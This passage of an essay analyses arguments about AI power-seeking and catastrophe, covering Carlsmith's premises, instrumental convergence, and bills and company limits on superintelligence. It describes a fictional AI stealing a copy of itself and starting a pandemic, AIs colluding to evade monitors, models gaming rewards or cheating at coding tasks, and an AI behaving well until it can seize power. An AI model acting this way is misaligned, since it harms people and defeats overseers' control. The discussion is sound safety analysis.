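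The distinction is right, and it means that whether a capable AI gains power depends in practice on what people let it do. But customers have reasons to let it do a lot, because an agent that can read their email, spend their money and change their code is more useful than one that has to ask permission each time. Bales and colleagues expect people to hand over some power voluntarily for this reason, and give the example of an army that lets AI control its drones. An AI might also take access that nobody gave it. In a British government test in 2026, AI broke into a simulated company network that had no active defenders.

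Kraus thinks defenders would have many chances to stop a hostile AI. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Defenders could take precautions against each stage, such as better security at AI companies and laboratories. They could also use cheap language models to check everything a stronger model writes for signs of a plot. By the time anyone builds a superintelligence, there may be billions of other capable AI agents that could oppose it.

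Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, so the agents might cooperate with each other against humanity. Much depends on whether the agents would fail in the same way. If ten monitors each have an independent 50% chance of catching a plot, it escapes all of them only about once in a thousand times. If the monitors are copies of one model with the same blind spots, it escapes half the time. Developers could test for this by planting plots and checking whether different models miss the same ones, though a superintelligence might think of plots that the testers hadn't.

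### Whether AI would seek power

The usual argument that a powerful system would cause harm relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as money and not being switched off, are useful for almost any final goal. Omohundro's chess computer example is based on this idea.

This argument has its own problem with definitions. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. If power is useful by definition, the claim that it would be useful to an AI is trivial. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, quoted in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, similarly objects that some definitions of power make the claim easy to establish but uninteresting. The risk argument requires that particular things, such as control over governments or power stations, would be useful to the AI that developers build.

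In that paper, the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to make the claim more informative by defining power without reference to the agent's goals. In his model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of results, or of probabilities of those results. He assumes that the agent always chooses the option with the best average result by its own standards. He represents ignorance of its goals by treating them as random, with every result equally likely to be the one it wants.

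Suppose an AI has to enter one of two rooms. The first has a door to the garden, and the second has doors to both the garden and the street. An AI that prefers the street will choose the second room. One that prefers the garden can reach it from either room, so it picks at random. If half of all possible AIs prefer each destination, 75% will enter the second room. Tarsney proves more generally that if one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If an option widens the possibilities in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept at least a small loss to get it.

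But most real choices close off some possibilities and open others. The example of a traveller who might end up in any of four cities illustrates his argument about such cases. With ticket A, she rules out one city and draws lots among the other three. With ticket B, she chooses a city and has a one-half chance of going there and a one-sixth chance of going to each of the others.

| | Chance of a good trip if she dislikes only one city | Chance of a good trip if she likes only one city |
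|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | 100% | 33% |
| Ticket B | 83% | 50% |

Neither ticket gives her more power in a sense that would predict her choice, because her choice depends on how easy she is to please, which we don't know. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict agents' choices when we know so little about their goals. Instrumental convergence is therefore true in some cases but doesn't predict what agents will choose in others.

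The argument that an AI would seek power is most useful for predicting what it would do if it had a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to do almost anything would help with almost any goal. Even then, the AI might not try if it expected to do very well anyway or if trying meant sacrificing too much. The argument is much less useful for prediction in a world with many strong rivals. Someone who doubts that capability would lead to power therefore also has a reason to doubt the step from power-seeking to harm, because an AI that expects to lose has less reason to try.

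Seeking power is also different from taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Each has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Conflict becomes likely when agents want different things and won't give way, which might happen between a paperclip maker and a city that needs steel.

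His proof also doesn't show that real AI systems have random goals, and he doesn't claim it does. Developers choose the training data and reward some kinds of behaviour, so the goals of future AI may be very unusual among all possible goals. Bales and colleagues think the argument would improve if its defenders said more about which goals AI is likely to have. Like Grace, they point out that the argument assumes AI will have goals, and they cite the engineer Eric Drexler, who has argued that people could build advanced AI without goals.

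The review gives two ways training could produce bad goals despite good intentions. Developers can reward the wrong thing, or an AI can learn a goal that fits its training but not new situations. In one experiment, an AI trained to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters learned to pick up shields, and it kept collecting them in places without monsters, where they were useless. Bales and colleagues present the whole argument as plausible but unproven, and conclude that it is still unsettled whether advanced AI would seek power.

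### From some power to all of it

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even a strong desire for power wouldn't be enough. He divides the usual claim into three:

- Power would help many agents achieve their goals.
- Many agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

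Only the last of these leads to catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the others. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For the risk argument to succeed, an AI would have to care so little about what happened to humanity, or so much about something else, that it would accept the loss.

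Thorstad grants that AI will probably have imperfect goals. But nobody would need to fear an AI whose only flaw was valuing green tea slightly too much. He thinks the standard examples of such goals are far from catastrophic. In one, researchers rewarded an AI for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. In another, an AI learned to open chests with keys, then started collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

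He also argues that such mistakes are typical of simple systems. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that it understood the instruction better than the tomato program would have, but weaker evidence about what a model would do with real power, because an AI can understand a moral reason without acting on it, as the dispute over orthogonality showed. Developers have also caught models cheating at programming tasks, even though the models could surely have explained why cheating was wrong.

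The bank example partly supports the pessimists. Thorstad doesn't rob banks, because he values other things more than money. An AI would need such values too, and would have to keep them when it had far more to gain. Defenders of the risk argument have to show that training is likely to leave those values out. So far they have shown that training often leaves something out, so a catastrophic omission is possible, but they haven't shown how probable it is.

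### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, avoided most of the dispute over "superintelligence" with an argument that doesn't require it. He was worried about what he called APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives. It can also work out what would happen if it gained more computing power or stopped people from turning it off.

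An AI could be an APS system even if it were very bad at poetry, but not if it never made plans, however well it predicted. AlphaGo plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go. Checking for each of these properties separately is much easier than checking whether an AI is "superintelligent".

Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability requires skill at tasks that bring *significant* power, which a bank or a newspaper has without being able to overpower humanity. He deliberately included systems that might not be very threatening, even in large numbers. He also declined to use "transformative AI" for systems that disempower humanity, because that transformation is the result he was trying to forecast. Defining superintelligence by its outcome makes the mistake he avoided, because it builds the result into the definition.

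In April 2021, he gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true:

| What happens by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them. | 80% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use. | 40% |
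| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% |
| This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity. | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. | 95% |

Multiplying them gives about 5%:

$$0.65 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

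The fifth premise covers much of the step from capability to power. A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas' worth, and Carlsmith thought people would more likely than not stop AI from going on to disempower everyone. A scenario definition would have put this doubt inside the first premise, where a reader might have missed it.

Carlsmith's numbers are now mainly of historical interest. By May 2022, he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Since then, companies have built and sold agents that write and run code for days, so a reader in late 2026 has much less reason to doubt the first two premises. If both were certain and the other four probabilities stayed the same, the total would be about 10%, but this isn't a current forecast because those four are just as old. Carlsmith also found that low and high guesses for the premises produced totals from about 1%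 to about 40%, and that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

Some critics object to any estimate that multiplies the probabilities of separate stages. Yudkowsky calls one version of the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so a writer can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by dividing the argument into more parts. Three premises at 80% each give 51%, while ten give 11%. People may also judge later premises without fully imagining that the earlier ones have come true. If AI had already caused a trillion dollars of damage, the world would have failed to prevent several disasters, which would be a reason to expect it to fail again.

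Carlsmith acknowledged these problems and tried to check for them by reducing the argument to three premises. He gave these probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because he already knew the first answer and tried to keep his probabilities consistent. He also accepted that catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, for example if people built APS systems out of curiosity rather than for profit. His total was therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

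Using fewer stages has its own risk, because someone who estimates the chance of "AI catastrophe" in one step may not notice how many separate things have to happen. I. J. Good's docile machine, a machine that seeks power and loses, and one that seeks power and wins all seem much alike if the only question is whether superintelligence will be dangerous. Separate stages are useful because they help people see where they disagree, even if multiplying the probabilities doesn't give a reliable estimate.

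### What people do before then

Kraus argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on three questions their book doesn't settle: how hard it is to give AI acceptable goals, whether an AI with bad goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. The first question corresponds roughly to the step from power to harm, and the second to the step from capability to power. The third affects both steps, because in the meantime people can change how they train AI and how well they defend themselves.

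In the book's story, Sable is already brilliant at mathematics when its training ends. Yet its developers do no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects AI when a terrible plague begins. Kraus finds this implausible in a world with such advanced AI. Europe already has an AI law, and developers already test their models for dangerous behaviour.

Kraus is probably right that the real world won't be as careless as the one in the story, but that doesn't mean the existing rules and tests would stop an AI like Sable.

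Carlsmith gives other examples of people holding back a technology. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and most countries have avoided cloning humans for ethical reasons. Early failures by AI could lead to similar restraint, but not if AI improved too quickly for people to learn from them, or if a company lost too much business by being careful. An AI with long-term goals might also give people no early failure to learn from, because it could behave well for years after its release, until some other crisis made an attempt at power worth the risk.

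### How much of the disagreement is about words

If most of the dispute came from different definitions, people could resolve it by agreeing on their terms. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) investigates where the dispute comes from, using 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Many guests discussed AI in these long interviews. Language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated ones.

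On extinction and similar risks, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different guest, 9,182 pairs in all, and judged that 82% conflicted. For each conflicting pair, they looked for premises that couldn't both be true. They then picked out the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two guests settled the others.

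| Type of root disagreement about existential risk | Average share |
|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% |
| What will happen | 26% |
| What is true now | 19% |
| What is good or bad | 11% |
| What words mean | 4% |

For example, no definition of superintelligence could settle these disagreements between the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, so that people can add safeguards along the way. Yampolskiy expects AI to keep modifying itself and thinks permanent control is impossible. In the models' analysis, the two men also disagree about whether well-behaved AI could defeat rogue AI, and whether past countermeasures against new technology are any guide when people may get no second chance.

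How often definitions cause disagreement depends on the subject. When guests discussed whether AI companions harm human relationships, definitions accounted for about 10% of root disagreements, because people disagreed about what counts as a genuine connection, though that figure comes from a much smaller sample.

The 4% figure has several weaknesses as an estimate for the whole debate. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and the same few hundred conclusions recur across thousands of pairs. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but that check didn't cover how the models later classified the disagreements. Some labels are debatable. The investor Marc Andreessen says that arguments for extinction risk can't be tested, and Yudkowsky describes a specific way an AI might escape. The models classified this as a disagreement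 about facts, though it is at least partly about what counts as a test.

The method could also miss the confusion that matters most here, which arises when people use "superintelligence" in different senses without saying so. One guest might predict superintelligence by 2030, meaning AI better than any individual, while another says it won't arrive before 2060, meaning AI better than all humanity combined. They may expect the same events, but if neither explains the word, a reader or a language model could easily record a disagreement about the future. The 4% therefore includes only the disputes about definitions that the models identified, and the true share could be higher.

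A different kind of study gives some reason to think it isn't much higher. Koçak and colleagues compare their results with a project by Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, who brought people with opposing views on AI risk together for months of structured discussion. Although the participants had plenty of time to ask each other what they meant, their views hardly converged, and they disagreed mainly about how AI would develop and what it would cause.

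## Definitions in treaties, laws and company safety rules

People who disagree about whether superintelligence would be dangerous may still have to vote on whether to ban it, and a ban needs a definition. That definition can mention danger without being circular, because a ban isn't an argument. Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 makes it an offence to have a dog that is dangerously out of control, but the Act isn't evidence that any particular dog is dangerous. Similarly, MIRI's draft treaty can ban any AI that could destroy humanity without begging the question, but its definition gives no evidence that such an AI is near.

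A law needs a test that officials can apply in time to prevent harm. The same Act bans pit bull terriers, which a police officer can recognise by their build. The ban covers some gentle dogs and misses some vicious dogs of other breeds, but the police can enforce it before anyone is bitten. Lawmakers who want to ban superintelligence can similarly define it by the danger or by something easier to recognise.

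### The 2025 statement and *Superintelligence Strategy*

In October 2025, scientists, politicians, religious leaders and artists called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and tens of thousands of people signed their *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its preamble defines superintelligence by capability, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". As in Bourgon's definition, "all humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together.

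Future of Life Institute's *prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* proposes a ban that lasts until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably". This condition makes sense only if a safe superintelligence is possible. If superintelligence were defined by a dangerous outcome, scientists could never reach that consensus, and the ban would be permanent.

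A capability definition also lets people sign for different reasons. The concerns in the preamble range from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to extinction. Someone who thinks no AI could defeat an army might still sign because of the first two.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang similarly define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect states to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. A state that wanted to prevent a rival's superintelligence would have to act before the rival finished it, so it couldn't wait to see whether the AI met the definition and would have to rely on signs such as the size of a data centre.

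*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes a recent warning from Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer. Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". This is a claim that greater capability would give a superintelligence power over people, which is not part of the definition in *Superintelligence Strategy*. There is also no scale of intelligence on which to measure "1000x smarter".

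### Banning something that doesn't exist

Governments have banned things that didn't exist, although an article in the magazine Persuasion objected that this is impossible. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states agreed not to put nuclear weapons into orbit, although none was known to have done so. In 2001, Britain banned human reproductive cloning when there were no human clones. The British law worked because it prohibited an act that doctors could already attempt, placing in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. A law on AI could similarly prohibit training runs above a certain size.

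The objection is stronger as a point about a ban's side effects. British lawmakers knew which procedure might produce a clone, so their ban hardly affected the rest of medicine. Nobody knows which training run would produce a superintelligence, so a ban that is sure to prevent it would also stop many harmless projects. Whether that is worth it depends on how likely and how bad the danger is, so the dispute returns to the factual premises of the risk argument.

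### Two American bills

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence that combines both kinds of definition. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an AI counts as a superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", if someone could easily modify it to do so, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

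The second half includes an AI that could take control without killing everyone, which MIRI's definition leaves out if read strictly. Joining the two halves with "or" also covers more of the risk than a capability definition does. In the earlier example of 100 possible futures, the joined definition would cover all 15 catastrophes, including the 3 that a capability definition would miss because a narrower AI caused them.

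This breadth is useful in a ban, but it can lead to equivocation in an argument. Someone could show that an AI meets the first half of the definition, call it a superintelligence, and then assume it has the power described in the second half. Because one legal term covers both halves, the mistake would be easy to miss.

The first half is also much easier to meet than the definition in the 2025 statement, because an AI only has to *match* people across a "broad range" of tasks. The leading models of late 2026 already do so in much of mathematics and programming, so a prosecutor could argue that the ban covers products on sale. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a stricter version, in which the AI must exceed human performance across "most domains". The difference matters to developers because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison, and the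 proposed federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had joined their conditions with "and" a year earlier, in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Under their bill, a superintelligence has, or could easily acquire, all of these characteristics:

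- It can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It may be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

The last phrase could be a comment on self-modifying AI or an extra condition. If it is a condition, an AI that could escape control but posed no serious risk wouldn't count as superintelligence, and "superintelligence poses unprecedented risks to humanity" would be true by definition. A senator who quoted the bill as evidence of those risks would only be showing how the bill defines the word.

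The ambiguity would do little harm because developers' duties depend on computing power rather than on the word. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to give it to the Department of Energy for testing, and could face fines of at least $1 million a day for releasing it without doing so. One purpose of the tests would be to help Congress find out whether AI could reach superintelligence or escape human control, so the bill treats the danger partly as an open question.

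The computing limit in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is already outdated. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The bill's tests would not have covered most of those models, although they are far more capable than anything available when the senators wrote it. The limit in MIRI's longer agreement is 100 times lower, which would cover more of today's models but also many harmless ones. Under the bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

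### "Super Intelligence" as the official name for all AI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", on their websites and in their reports and letters. The order, which appears in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that, given objectives set by people, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

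A spam filter fits this description, so under the order's definition, people built a Super Intelligence decades ago and premise 1 of the risk argument is already true. Premise 2 would then mean that a spam filter could overpower humanity.

The order is a stipulation, so it can't be false. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey noted the next day in *AI by any other name?* that it left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. But Trump asked his science adviser to propose, within 60 days, a new statutory definition that reflects the capabilities praised in the order, such as amplifying human ingenuity.

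Until a new definition replaces the old one, the order is an example of Stevenson's technique of changing a term's emotional force without changing what it describes. Trump had complained that "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake". Hindustan Times links the new name to the public's increasingly negative view of AI and cites a poll in which 71% wanted stricter rules.

A week before the order, Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", and announced the change of name in the same speech. Casar replied that experts were warning that superintelligence could kill countless people, and that Trump wanted to encourage it. Trump probably meant AI in general, in which case he and Casar were using the word with different meanings.

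Evidence is just as easy to misread. Suppose an agency reports that its staff could switch off all 500 of the Super Intelligence systems it ran last year. If those systems sort letters and predict demand for passports, none of them could have resisted, so the report doesn't show that people can control superintelligence in the older sense. Similarly, if another agency reports that its Super Intelligence gives wrong tax advice in one answer out of twenty, that is a poor reason to think that an AI far better than humans at nearly everything would be too clumsy to be dangerous.

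The mistake can also go the other way. A reader who sees a good argument that superintelligence could escape human control might want the weather service to switch off its forecasting software. A voter might oppose the Sanders–Casar bill in the belief that it would ban every chatbot. (With the wording "a broad range of domains", that belief wouldn't be entirely silly.)

Capital letters and a space are supposed to distinguish the official term from the technical one, but the two sound the same in a speech. Government documents also use the new term inconsistently. Giella found both names on a State Department page, and "AI" in half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence. California's governor has told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to use "SI" only for leading language models that have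 reached or are close to "the high bar of super intelligence". Readers who find the term in an American document written after September 2026 therefore have to check who wrote it to know what it means.

### Limiting AI by how well it predicts text

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes "relative to people", instead of a ban. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly well-intentioned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. They say "may", so they treat loss of control as a risk of greater capability to guard against, not as part of what "superintelligence" means.

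Their preferred yardstick is **perplexity**, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. If the tokens that really came next had probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_N$, then:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

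Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

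*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

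Developers can check the loss while training a model, so they could stop before crossing a limit. But they can't tell from a loss of 0.70 whether the model is twice or ten times as clever as the best expert, so someone would still have to decide which loss would put a model too far above human ability. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

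Kaplan (2026) replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, using Anthropic's own figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems and write code, which can make it far more capable without changing the loss.

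Kaplan compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number:

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness: step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Judging AI by loss alone would therefore have missed most of the progress in between.

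Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate the measure once it became a limit. Even honest comparisons are difficult, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a paragraph equally well, each with a total loss of 20. If one divides the paragraph into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, a difference more than twice that between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Developers could avoid this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would also need to test their models on the same text. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which it is unlikely to share with competitors.

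Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. If they reward the wrong thing, a model can learn to cheat to get the reward. The limit could then leave AI just as capable while making premise 3, the step from power to harm, more likely to be true.

He would have developers run benchmarks on finished models, test directly whether AI can evade monitoring, track how much it speeds up AI research, let outside auditors work inside their companies, and wait before using a new model to help build its successor. Combining these measures is more work than reading one number off a graph, and the parties would have to agree on what to do when the measures conflict. But this approach would have caught o3, and testing for evasion comes closer to what people fear than measuring text prediction does.

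### A dangerous ability that people can test

Companies can also set a limit by what an AI could do in the world, if the feat is small enough to test. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In the April 2025 version, a model can reach this level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. This works like a scenario definition because it depends on the target's defences as well as the model's skill. Unlike destroying humanity, however, breaking into a computer network can be tested safely, on a network the testers built for the purpose.

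Suppose testers build and harden a simulated company network without deliberately leaving a way in. They give an AI the general goal of taking over the network, and it succeeds in all ten attempts without human help, while an older model fails ten times. The cost of each attempt would also matter, because an attacker could afford to repeat a cheap one many times.

If the testers had switched off the AI's safeguards and nobody was defending the network during the attack, the result would be strong evidence that the AI is skilled at attacking hardened networks. It would be weaker evidence about how often an attack on a real company would succeed, because the AI might still fail against an alert security team.

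A success on this test is also stronger evidence than a failure. A model that gets into the network has shown that it can do so under those conditions, whereas the older model might have succeeded with better instructions or more time. Before using such a test to declare a model safe, a regulator would have to try hard to make the model succeed, and would have to update the network as companies' real defences changed.

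A "Critical" rating in cybersecurity would support one part of premise 2, that AI can acquire a skill useful for gaining power. It would not mean that the model could overpower humanity, which, unlike a company's network, has armies and can grow food and repair power lines. To show that, someone would have to test the other skills and then find out whether an AI could combine them against people who were fighting back.
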